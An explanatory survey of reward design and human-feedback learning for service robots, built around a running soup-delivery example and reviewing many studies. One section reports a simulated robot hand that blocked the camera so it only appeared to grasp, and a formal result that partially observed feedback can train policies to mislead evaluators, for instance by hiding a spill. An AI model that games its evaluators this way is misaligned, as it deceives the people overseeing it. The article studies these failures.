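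A robot that knows this could still take the risk if it maximised its average expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of possible intended rewards and had the robot choose the path with the best worst case across the sample. In their simulations, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the formula literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no way to label lava. The task was much harder for every method when software first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

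The soup robot could use the same method. Suppose the designer wrote the formula without a kitchen penalty for a restaurant whose shortest route avoids the kitchen. After somebody moves the furniture, the shortest route takes 12 steps, 4 of them in the kitchen. Before the move, any penalty p per kitchen step from, say, 0 to 5 would have produced the same deliveries. The kitchen route now returns −11.2 in the worst case (p = 5), and the long route always returns 7.0, so the robot takes the long route.

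The method gives the opposite result if the short route went through the kitchen from the start. The robot then assumes that the designer saw it cross the kitchen and was satisfied. In the example, the probability that p is 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.10, just as it would if the owner had compared the two routes and picked the short one. Inverse reward design can therefore protect people in settings the designer never considered, but it makes the robot more confident about anything the designer overlooked in the original setting.

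It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. If the restaurant owner opened a new passage to save the robot time, the robot would keep using the old route. They expected the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

### One reward per setting, and new settings to test

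If a written reward is only evidence about the setting it was written for, the designer doesn't need to find one formula that works everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each test setting and used software to work out a common one.

For example, a designer might choose p = 0.5 for the restaurant with the 30-step detour and p = 1.5 for the one with the 60-step detour. The software treats each number only as evidence of how the robot should behave in that restaurant. Any p above 0.45 produces the right behaviour in the first restaurant and any p above 1.2 does in the second, so the software infers that p is probably above 1.2. Averaging the two numbers would give 1.0, which would send the robot through the kitchen in the second restaurant.

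Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 who set four weights for a simulated robot arm near a person, a table and a vase. On average, writing a separate reward for each setting took 51% less time than writing one for all settings. It also reduced regret, the gap between the robot's return and the best possible return, by 70% in new settings.

The advantage was greatest when each setting contained some but not all of the things that mattered. When every setting contained all of them, the two methods did about equally well, because the designer had to balance all the criteria each time. The participants had an easier task than a real designer in one respect, because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take.

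Somebody still has to choose the test settings, and a designer who has never thought about a salad bar won't include one. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had software propose the settings. The software tracks all the rewards that fit the designer's work so far and looks for the setting where the designer's next reward would narrow them down most. After a designer has settled on p = 0.5 in the first restaurant, every value of p above 0.45 is still possible. A layout with a 60-step detour would divide these values at 1.2, so the software might show the designer that layout before the owner buys a salad bar.

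He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other cars and obstacles. Fourteen robotics experts from their own university took part in a study of reward design. Rewards designed with the proposed settings led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those designed with random settings or the most crowded ones. Some of the revealing settings looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash. In other cases the car broke none of the researchers' seven rules but narrowly missed another vehicle, which an automatic collision check would not have flagged.

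The software can propose only settings that its simulator can produce. The simulator in He and Dragan's paper varied the starting positions of cars and obstacles. A restaurant version that varied only the positions of tables and walls could produce the salad bar, but not a child who walks into the aisle while looking the other way.

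## What has human feedback achieved on service tasks?

Most experiments on learning from feedback use simulated robots, simulated people or both. In a few trials, real people have reacted to robots that serve drinks, move cubes, fold laundry or make coffee. Their feedback sometimes changed only what the robot did next and sometimes permanently changed the reward or the policy.

### One button in a restaurant

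*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to the soup example. The team, from the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, set up a mock restaurant at an event. A wheeled robot with an arm took visitors' spoken orders, fetched the items and served them. GPT-4o chose the robot's actions one at a time from a list of skills such as moving and grasping.

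A robot that mishears an order can't detect that it is fetching the wrong drink. One team therefore put a single button on a tablet. Pressing it signals only that something has gone wrong. The software then sends GPT-4o the order and the actions so far, and GPT-4o infers what failed and replans the rest of the task.

| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 91 | 133 |
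| Orders | 38 | 50 |
| Successes without a press | 21 | 35 |
| Successes after a press | – | 8 |
| Failures | 17 | 7 |
| Success rate | 55% | 86% |

The success rate rose by 31 percentage points, but only 16 of those came from the button, which recovered 8 of 50 orders. The other 15 arose because the robot got 70% of the second group's orders right without help, compared with 55% of the first group's. The groups consisted of different people, and those in the second may have spoken more clearly or ordered easier items. The difference may also have been luck, since a gap this large would turn up about one time in six even if the robot were equally likely to get either group's orders right without help.

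On the other hand, the first group had more failures for the button to correct. In the second group, 15 orders went wrong and the button saved 8 of them, or 53%. If it had saved the same share of the first group's 17 failures, that group's success rate would have risen 24 points, from 55% to 79%. The button therefore probably raises the success rate by about 16 to 24 points, though even that range is rough because there were so few orders.

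Visitors pressed the button only 8 times, and it recovered 8 orders. So every press seems to have worked, and nobody seems to have pressed it during the seven orders that failed. Terashima and colleagues reported that some visitors didn't notice the robot's mistake. Others, especially primary-school children, tended not to use the button even when the robot failed, perhaps because they found it hard to predict what the robot would do next.

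Visitors at the event watched the robot closely, which diners in the middle of a conversation won't do. If the visitors had caught only 4 of the 15 mistakes, the success rate would have been 78%.

In a questionnaire, 36 people from each group also rated how anxious they felt about the robot on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it. Terashima and colleagues suggested that just having the button reassures people, since over 90% of the visitors never pressed it. That may be true, but the robot also made fewer mistakes in front of the group with the button, which would make people calmer too.

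The presses changed the plan for the current order but did not train a reward, so if the robot misheard the next guest in the same way, somebody would have to press again. A better reward might not have helped much with these failures, because the main causes were errors in recognising speech and objects. A reward function that relied on the same misheard order would have scored the wrong drink as correct.

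### Driving through a café and a living room

Feedback can also change how a robot behaves on every later trip. Dance and Choi (2020), of Naver Labs Europe, used preference comparisons to adapt a robot that delivers drinks in a café.

Dance and Choi's policy takes seven numbers as an extra input. Four limit how fast the robot may drive and turn, and how quickly it may change either speed. The other three belong to the reward: the shortest acceptable time to a collision with something that moves, the penalty for going below that time, and the penalty for an emergency stop. They trained the policy once, in a simulator with many floor plans, on many combinations of these numbers. They could then change the robot's behaviour by changing the numbers, without retraining between questions.

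Five people then compared pairs of trips and said which was better suited to the café. After 100 answers, 20 from each person, the software chose the seven numbers it predicted people would like best. The same five people compared videos of the robot with these settings and with random ones, and preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs. The random settings came from ranges that a navigation expert considered sensible. A comparison with the expert's best guess would have been a harder test.

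In this method, people's answers help choose the robot's top speed within the expert's range. Once the software has set that speed, the robot can't exceed it, even if going faster would earn more reward. A penalty for speeding wouldn't guarantee this, just as the kitchen penalty in the soup example stopped working when the detour became longer. Because the limits are only inputs, a café could also use gentle settings for full cups and faster ones for the dirty cups on the way back.

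People can give feedback remotely. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) left a small wheeled robot in a living room to learn to drive around obstacles to a goal. Over eight hours, 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, gave 453 answers about which of two situations was closer to the goal. The same method taught a robot arm to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 people in about an hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations given by remote control.

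The answers only influenced where the robot explored next. The policy learned from the robot's own trips by treating each place it reached as if it had been the goal. A wrong answer could therefore waste time, but it didn't teach the robot that the wrong place was the right one.

### Comments turned into reward code

In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2026) let people say what they wanted in their own words and turned their comments into reward code. They hired annotators through the freelance website Upwork to watch a simulated robot arm handle balls, cubes, fruit and a drawer, and to comment on what it should do differently or do next. One wrote, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down."

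GPT-4o first works out what a comment refers to, for example that "it" means the ball, and carries over earlier wishes. It then divides the new task into stages, and a second language model, o1-mini, writes the reward code. The software trains a policy on each of up to three versions of the code, and the annotator picks the best of the resulting videos.

Annotators were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old for 86% of the 116 comments. The average success rate was 87%, but this measures how often the robot met the success condition in its own reward code, which may not match what the annotator meant. For example, one annotator asked the robot to push a ball to a place next to a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it there, but the annotator chose one that pushed the ball gently and never got it there, so its success rate was zero. Overall,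 annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. A loop like Eureka, which keeps the highest-scoring candidate, would have chosen differently in the other cases.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Eureka and Text2Reward with a single round of human comments. ROSETTA satisfied people more often than the other two when a comment changed the task, such as by asking for the cubes in a new order. When a comment only corrected how the robot did the same task, the three methods were about equally good.

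The annotators' rules barred them from referring to earlier events, so the test did not cover requests like "bring a different drink from last time". The trial with a real robot arm was small, with four pairs of comments about arranging coloured cubes. The arm succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first comment and 80% after the second.

Reward code can use only what the software can measure. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that such code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. For example, if a simulator doesn't model liquids, a comment about spilled soup can't usefully change the reward.

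### Tidying a table

Other researchers have left out the numerical reward. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan how a robot should tidy up, and adds feedback to the model's prompt as text. In this approach, called in-context learning, the model uses the examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

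A person can state a preference, such as laying everything flat instead of stacking it. They can also move an object after the robot has put it down, and the language model infers the preference from the change. The prompt also describes physical problems, such as a collision or an attempt to put something into a closed container. A simulator reports these problems during tests, and an observer reports them in a real room. The model revises the plan until it fits both the preference and the physical limits.

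Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated tables with and without in-context learning, and scored how well it applied a preference to a new scene. In-context learning raised the score from 67 to 85 with plain boxes and cylinders, but only from 89 to 93 with everyday objects. The difference is probably because a language model can already predict where a cup or a book belongs, but nothing about a plain cylinder suggests where its owner wants it.

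The team showed two examples of a real robot arm tidying a table but gave no success rate. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old, so a current model would probably plan better.

### Choosing how to ask about side effects

A robot that needs correcting at every turn saves a waiter little work. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) therefore lets the robot choose what kind of feedback to ask for. The robot already has a reward for its task, but it has to learn penalties for side effects such as breaking a vase. It can ask a person to approve an action, choose between two actions, demonstrate an action or correct one. It can also track where the person is looking.

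Each kind of feedback takes some effort from the person, who may not respond. The robot weighs that effort and the chance of no response against how much it expects to learn, and it sometimes tries a kind of feedback it has rarely used. It also asks more questions in the types of situation where its predictions were least accurate.

Anand and Saisubramanian compared their method with alternatives, including always asking for the feedback that is easiest for a person to give. In four simulated environments, their method caused about as little damage as the alternatives or less. When only one kind of feedback was used, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest questions, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly.

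Avoiding side effects usually makes a robot less efficient at its task. In a simulated city where the robot was supposed to stay off the grass, the average trip had a cost of 49 with the learned penalties and 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. A robot that knew the true penalties from the start had a cost of 51, so the longer trips were mostly justified.

A program gave the answers in three of the environments, and in the fourth they came from recordings of people playing an arcade game. The robot also started with values for how much effort each kind of feedback took and how likely people were to give it. With real waiters, it would have to learn these values too.

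### Large policies that practise

The most impressive results come from large vision-language-action models. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used practice and human feedback to improve one of these models. Their two-armed robot makes espresso on a professional machine, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes.

The policy first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the robot then practised each task. People labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over by remote control when the robot made a mistake. The reward is simple:

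- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 for every other step

If the soup robot used this reward with C = 100 and a refusal counted as an immediate failure, the return would depend on how much of the trip the labeler had seen.

| What the robot does | Steps | Return if the person sees only the table | Return if the person watches the whole trip |
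|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the soup to table 7 through the kitchen | 12 | −11 | −111 |
| Carries the soup to table 7 around the kitchen | 30 | −29 | −29 |
| Carries the soup to table 3 | 6 | −105 | −105 |
| Refuses the order | 0 | −100 | −100 |

If the person watches the whole trip and fails any delivery that enters the kitchen, the long route has the highest return, even if the detour grows to 60 steps (−59). If the detour is blocked, refusing becomes the best option. Nobody has to find the right penalty per kitchen step, because the person's verdict combines all the criteria. But if the person sees only the soup on table 7, both routes count as successes and the kitchen route has a return 18 points higher.

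How the people define success therefore matters a great deal. For espresso, Amin and colleagues required the robot to complete every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds). In one laundry test, the shirt's collar had to face up. The scoring guide in *π0.7* (2026), a paper on a later model, lists the espresso steps that the robot must complete in order but doesn't mention spills.

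The robot learns from labelled actions rather than maximising this reward by ordinary trial and error. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action turns out sufficiently better than predicted, the software labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". It always labels an expert's corrections "positive". The policy learns from both kinds of action, and after training the software prompts it for positive ones.

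On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the robot also learned from its own practice and the success labels. Amin and colleagues thought corrections mainly help with large mistakes. Even experts don't intervene consistently, and a correction is a poor way to teach a robot to work slightly faster.

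### Corrections with a reason

A robot that copies a correction may learn only what to do in that exact situation. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) used only three to eight corrections per task, but the person who took over from the robot also gave the reason in a sentence. For example, the reason might be to keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate.

A vision-language model turns the correction and the sentence into a short program. The program contains a condition for when the rule applies, such as "while placing the mug", and a penalty for breaking it, such as how far the mug tilts. The software then checks on the recording that the penalty is higher just before the person took over than during the correction. If it isn't, the model revises the program.

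Later, when the robot is about to make a similar mistake, the policy generates several possible movements. The software predicts the result of each and picks the one with the lowest cost, without changing the policy.

Bahety and colleagues tested a robot in a simulated kitchen, where it had to place a mug in a coffee machine. After eight corrections, the robot succeeded in 84% of 25 test scenes with new object positions. When they instead retrained the policy on at least as many corrections, the robot succeeded in 28%. Across three simulated tasks, retraining helped when the objects were exactly where they had been during the corrections, but not when they had moved.

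The tasks on a real arm included loading a coffee pod and putting an item on a shelf. The robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. But its lead over the uncorrected policy was not statistically clear when objects were in new positions in a familiar scene. The programs can't express contact forces, so a person couldn't use this method to teach the arm to hold a glass more gently.

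### How many answers, from whom, and for which rooms?

| Trial | Feedback | Who gave it | Test in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terashima and colleagues | 8 button presses in 50 orders | Visitors at an event | None |
| Dance and Choi | 100 comparisons | 5 participants | None after the comparisons |
| Balsells and colleagues, living room | 453 comparisons | 40 crowd workers | None |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 116 comments, each asking for a change | Hired annotators | None |
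| Li and colleagues | Stated preferences and moved objects | People, with preset preferences in tests | New simulated scenes |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Several kinds, within a budget | Mostly a program | None |
| Amin and colleagues | A label for every attempt, plus corrections | Human raters and expert operators | Laundry in a new home |
| Bahety and colleagues | 3 to 8 corrections per task, with reasons | A human operator | New object positions and scenes |

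The counts aren't directly comparable, because one correction usually contains far more information than one comparison. Comments are a promising compromise, since they require no skill at remote control. Bıyık reported in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that robots learned almost twice as fast from comments as from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one attempt at a time.

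The number of answers needed also depends on what the robot can already do. Dance and Choi's participants only had to help choose seven numbers for a policy that could already drive. Balsells and colleagues' robot had to learn to cross the room, starting from about ten demonstrations. Bahety and colleagues needed only a handful of corrections because their policy had already learned from a large amount of data how to handle objects. A restaurant that buys a capable robot might therefore need only a few dozen answers from its staff to adjust it, though teaching it a new skill would probably take many more.

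There is less evidence about new layouts. The best comes from Bahety and colleagues, who used the same corrections to derive rules and to retrain a policy. The rules carried over to new scenes, but the retrained policy did not. Suppose a waiter steers the soup robot around the kitchen. If the robot learns only the turns, it may drive into a salad bar the owner adds next month, whereas a rule to stay out of the kitchen would still apply. The laundry test in a new home is also encouraging, but that robot stands in one place while it works, so the test is weak evidence about finding a way through an unfamiliar room.

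In two of the trials, the people who gave the feedback also judged the result. Dance and Choi's five participants preferred the settings their own answers had produced, and Srivastava and colleagues' annotators rated the robot's response to their own comments. Both trials suggest a robot can adapt to the people who teach it. A restaurant would also need to know whether guests who gave no feedback like the result.

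## Which criteria does human feedback fail to teach?

Suppose the restaurant owner compares a thousand pairs of deliveries, and every delivery ends at table 7. From the owner's answers, the robot can learn about speed, spills and the kitchen, but nothing about table 3. The reward for reaching the right table adds the same amount to both returns in each pair and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so any value for that reward fits the answers equally well.

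Rare differences are slow to learn for the same reason. If 1% of pairs differ in which table gets the soup, the probability that 100 randomly chosen pairs include no such difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The owner would have to answer 299 questions to bring that probability below 5%, and on average only three of them would involve a difference in table. Collecting more answers eventually solves this problem, but it doesn't help with a criterion that never varies.

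One well-chosen question works much better. Suppose it is equally likely at first that only table 7 counts or that any table would do. If the owner compares the 6-step delivery to table 3 with the 30-step delivery to table 7 and picks the second, the probability that only table 7 counts rises to 92%. But the software can choose this question only if its list of things that might matter includes the table.

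### Asking about neglected criteria

People who demonstrate a task rarely attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues' method looks for this kind of variation:

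1. A language model removes criteria that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.
2. The software measures how much each remaining criterion varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't care about the criterion. Wide variation suggests neglect.
3. The robot names the neglected criterion in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
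4. The software learns about the named criterion mainly from the new demonstrations, and about the others mainly from the old ones.

Twelve people tried this by guiding a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the neglected criterion, the learned reward improved by about 2% of the gap between the best and worst movements. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without giving a reason, or showed what it had learned so far before asking. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which criterion it had neglected.

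The improvement depended on the fourth step. When the software treated all demonstrations alike, those given after an explanation also made the reward worse. The researchers supplied the correct criterion, so the study did not test whether the software could find it in real people's demonstrations.

The software can't reliably learn how much a criterion matters if that criterion never varies across the demonstrations. For example, if the shortest route to table 7 avoids the kitchen in every demonstration, the number of kitchen steps is always zero. At best the software learns nothing from this, and at worst it infers that the waiter deliberately avoided the kitchen.

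In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons, which take less physical effort. The software keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the criteria people attended to and discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected criteria, so the most informative questions are about them. The robot also tells the person what to look at.

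In simulation, the discarding step alone improved the robot's behaviour by 13% after five questions, over a standard method that kept everything from the demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, discarding and explaining each helped, and the two together helped most. Explanations also lowered participants' rated workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one neglected criterion, answers guided by an explanation improved the reward at first and then made it worse. These answers taught the robot about that criterion but not how to weigh it against the others. Some participants in the study noticed this problem, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named criterion.

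In a final test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. It was supposed to stay clear of both and avoid pointing the blade at the cat. Learning took place in simulation, and the real arm performed only the best-rated movements. Each set of demonstrations neglected one of the three criteria. After ten questions, the targeted method kept the knife away from both the cat and the stove in every case. The standard method brought the knife much closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove.

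When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, even random questions worked, because the stored movements pointed the knife in many directions and almost any pair differed in blade direction. Few movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so pairs that showed how to balance the two were rarer. The software also measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge while seeming to keep well away.

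If no two routes through a restaurant differ on some criterion, software can generate a layout in which they do. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes software that does this for a delivery robot. It takes several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and plans the best route for each. It then changes the map, for example by replacing grass with gravel, to make a comparison of two routes as informative as possible.

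With ten simulated users, this method found the right reward within about 15 questions, while the next-best method sometimes failed and otherwise needed about 25. On new grid maps, the learned rewards gave returns that were on average within 0.7% of the best possible, compared with 4.4% for the next-best method. He and Dragan's software also proposed new settings, but the designer had to provide a new reward for each one instead of a comparison.

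All three methods start from a list of candidate criteria. Because "distance to the laptop" is on the list, the methods can reveal that the demonstrations neglected it. If the list doesn't include spills, the robot will never ask about them.

### One correction, several rules

When a person corrects a robot, the robot learns that something was wrong, but often not what. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." The correct rule may be to keep drinks away from laptops, or to keep them away from edges. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine under the first rule but wrong under the second.

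Repeating the correction doesn't help. If both rules are equally likely at first, they remain equally likely after a hundred objections to the same glass in the same spot. The robot needs a different scene or a different kind of feedback. The easiest remedy is to ask the person for a reason, as Bahety and colleagues did with their operators. Researchers in three recent projects tried to learn more from people who don't give a reason.

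If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, CRAFT relies on that verdict. Otherwise, it combines predictions from similar past scenes, from about 1,800 possible rules and from a third learner for requirements that the rules can't express. It gives more weight to whichever of these has best predicted earlier verdicts. CRAFT records whether a movement succeeded separately from whether the person accepted the result, so a dropped glass doesn't count as evidence about where glasses belong.

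Zhang and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated sites. Each acceptable action scored 1, each unacceptable one −1, and doing nothing 0. In new scenes, CRAFT averaged 0.56 per job and memory alone averaged 0.49, while a robot that knew the true rule scored 0.86. Perception errors caused part of this gap. When a simpler version of the learner received the objects' true positions and colours instead of estimates from camera images, its score rose from 0.55 to 0.68.

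In a smaller trial, a simulated robot pushed objects to places that satisfied a hidden requirement. CRAFT completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably, and an agent built on the language model GPT-6.1-sol completed 94. CRAFT asked fewer optional questions (6 against 11) but attempted more wrong actions (13 against 9). It also did slightly worse after the requirement changed without notice, as it might when a new restaurant owner wants the bread on the other side of the plate. CRAFT completed 21 of those 30 jobs acceptably, and the other agent completed 23.

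In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person correct the robot by moving objects around it instead of moving its arm. Pushing the arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, its posture and the length of its path. If the person instead drags a virtual laptop out of the way while the robot repeats the same movement, only the laptop's position changes.

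They tested this on a scene with a cup next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of the models trained on corrections to the robot's path learned which object to avoid. Of the models trained on edits to the scene, one learned a rule close to the right one, while others avoided too large an area. Edits suit preferences about objects better than preferences about movement. For example, moving the furniture wouldn't teach a robot to drive more gently.

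The moment a person steps in is also informative. If the owner stops the robot as it nears the laptop, well before it reaches the table edge, the laptop is the more likely reason. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned this idea into comparisons in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. The software assumes that the person found the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they intervened, and that they preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned.

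Wang and Fitzgerald couldn't observe what people valued, so they used two indirect tests. Comparisons from after the intervention worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it worked best for predicting when the person would step in, typically to within about a second. Combining the two kinds of comparison worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections the software had not seen.

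| Work | What the researchers tested | What they still plan |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated robots with simulated requirements and feedback | Physical robots and human feedback |
| Ngui and colleagues | Examples that the researchers made themselves | A study of how people choose between moving the robot and editing the scene |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a real arm | Using the learned values to change a robot's behaviour |

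### Faults that people miss or cannot see

In OpenAI's 2017 account of Christiano and colleagues' method, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people who compared the clips approved of this behaviour because they couldn't judge depth, and more comparisons from the same view would have reinforced it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

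Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that a person who sees only part of an attempt judges it by the average return they expect given what they saw. Even with unlimited answers, training then leads to the policy that people estimate has the highest return, which may not be the one with the highest true return. They proved that if the two differ, the trained policy makes people overestimate how well it did, gives up some true return to correct an underestimate, or both.

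After a spill, a soup robot with the first fault might turn the stained side of the bowl away from the camera. A robot with the second might drive ten extra steps past the owner's desk, losing 1 point, to show that the bowl is still full.

Sometimes people can work out what they didn't see. An owner who watches only table 7 but knows the building can tell that soup arriving after 12 steps came through the kitchen. But if the robot crosses the kitchen and then waits 18 steps before entering the dining room, the owner can't distinguish this from the 30-step detour. Lang and colleagues found that if software models what people see, it can sometimes recover the true reward from their answers, but in other cases the answers don't contain enough information.

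People also miss visible faults. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each watch a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into holes. Participants could push the arm to correct it. Half supervised a reliable robot that would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and half an unreliable one that would have succeeded in 25%. The researchers reported that people missed 11.3% of the unreliable robot's failures but only 2.8% of the reliable robot's, and suggested that people may give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

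These figures don't fit the rest of the paper. The unreliable robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 attempts, so people who missed 11.3% of its failures would have missed about five. At most 16 attempts were successes, so failures would make up roughly a quarter of the attempts that people left alone, but the paper reports 4.1%.

Swapping the two labels makes the numbers fit. People would then have missed about 4% of the unreliable robot's failures and 7% of the reliable robot's, which suggests that they watched the reliable robot less carefully, as the researchers had originally predicted. Of the attempts that people left alone, about 11% would be failures for the unreliable robot and 3% for the reliable one.

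On either reading, a robot that treats silence as approval will count some failures as successes. The participants had nothing else to do and expected a bonus for the robot's successes, so waiters with their hands full would probably miss more failures, as some of the visitors in Terashima and colleagues' mock restaurant did. If people miss failures at random, more feedback helps, because other people will catch them on other occasions. If nobody can see the failure, the restaurant needs to give people a better view or add another sensor.

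### Praise, changing habits and disagreement

In reinforcement learning, a reward evaluates what the robot has just done, but people also use feedback for other purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The participants used the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1, and could attach it to a particular object.

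About 70% of the feedback was positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of the training, when the robot still did little right. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. People may also have stopped criticising it because it didn't visibly react. Fifteen of the 18 people also rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next. The learning algorithm counted this as praise for whatever the robot had just done.

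People also gave more feedback as training went on and they realised that it was having an effect. All but one of the participants still managed to teach the task, but these habits can distort a reward. Suppose a waiter gives the soup robot +1 on 70% of its steps and −1 on the rest. The average is 0.4 per step, or 0.3 after the step penalty. A robot that adds up this feedback gains from every extra step, on average, so it does best by never arriving. Comparisons avoid this problem because a teacher who likes everything still has to pick one of two deliveries.

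People also adjust their corrections to how well the robot has been performing. When the robot moved directly towards its target, participants in Wang and colleagues' study stopped the reliable robot with 14% of its path left on average, and the unreliable one with 5% left. An early correction may therefore mean that the mistake was serious, or only that the person expected the robot to do better. Software that learns from the timing of corrections should take the robot's recent performance into account.

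Disagreement between teachers is harder to fix. Suppose the owner thinks each kitchen step deserves a penalty of 1, while a diner doesn't care about the kitchen and wants hot soup. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner prefers the 30-step route to the route through the kitchen 90% of the time, and the diner prefers it 14% of the time. If the software pools equal numbers of answers from both, the 30-step route wins 52% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting penalty p is 0.47.

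This penalty is barely above the 0.45 needed to keep the robot out of the kitchen, and it matches neither person's wishes. If diners give 60% of the answers, p falls to 0.39 and the robot drives through the kitchen. So the route depends on who answered more questions, and collecting more answers in the same proportions only narrows the estimate around the same compromise. Bystanders, such as a child at the next table, may have the most to lose and give no answers.

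The software could learn a separate reward function from each person's answers, but somebody would still have to decide whose preference prevails on each criterion. A diner could reasonably choose whether the robot sings, but not whether it may enter the kitchen.

### Learning the wrong cue

A learned reward can match nearly every human answer and still lead to bad behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments with plenty of comparisons and all the information needed to work out the true reward. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons about as well as those they had trained on, but policies trained on these rewards did very badly under the true reward. The learned rewards even gave higher scores to these policies than to policies trained on the true reward.

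The learned rewards were based on features that merely tended to accompany good behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates a similar mistake with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin the player must collect is always on the right, so a learner can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. If table 7 is the only table by the window in every clip, a soup robot could likewise learn to deliver to the window, and the owner wouldn't notice until somebody moved the table.

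Testing the learned reward on more clips of the same kind doesn't reveal this, because the table and the window still go together in those clips. Training the robot on the reward can separate them, because it pushes the robot towards whatever scores highest, including situations that no clip showed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, also distinguishes a reward that fits people's answers from one that is safe to optimise. One remedy it describes is to lower the reward where the estimate is least reliable. Like inverse reward design, this would discourage the robot from trying an unfamiliar but useful passage.

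Another remedy is to collect examples of bad behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only seemed to complete the task. They blamed training data that consists mostly of successes, because failures are expensive to collect and researchers often filter them out or don't release them. Adding even a modest number of real failures brought the models closer to human judgement.

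As with the thousand deliveries to table 7, a model trained on very few spills has little basis for penalising them. More examples of spills would help, but a restaurant should not let a robot pour hot soup over guests to collect them. A developer could instead use cold water and a dummy, or a simulator that models liquids well enough.

Asking for human feedback throughout training can also catch a wrong cue, as Christiano and colleagues found when they kept asking about the robot's latest behaviour. The owner would then see clips of the robot delivering soup to the wrong table by the window and reject them. This works only if someone looks at the new behaviour and can see what is wrong with it.

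### When a fixed rule is the better tool

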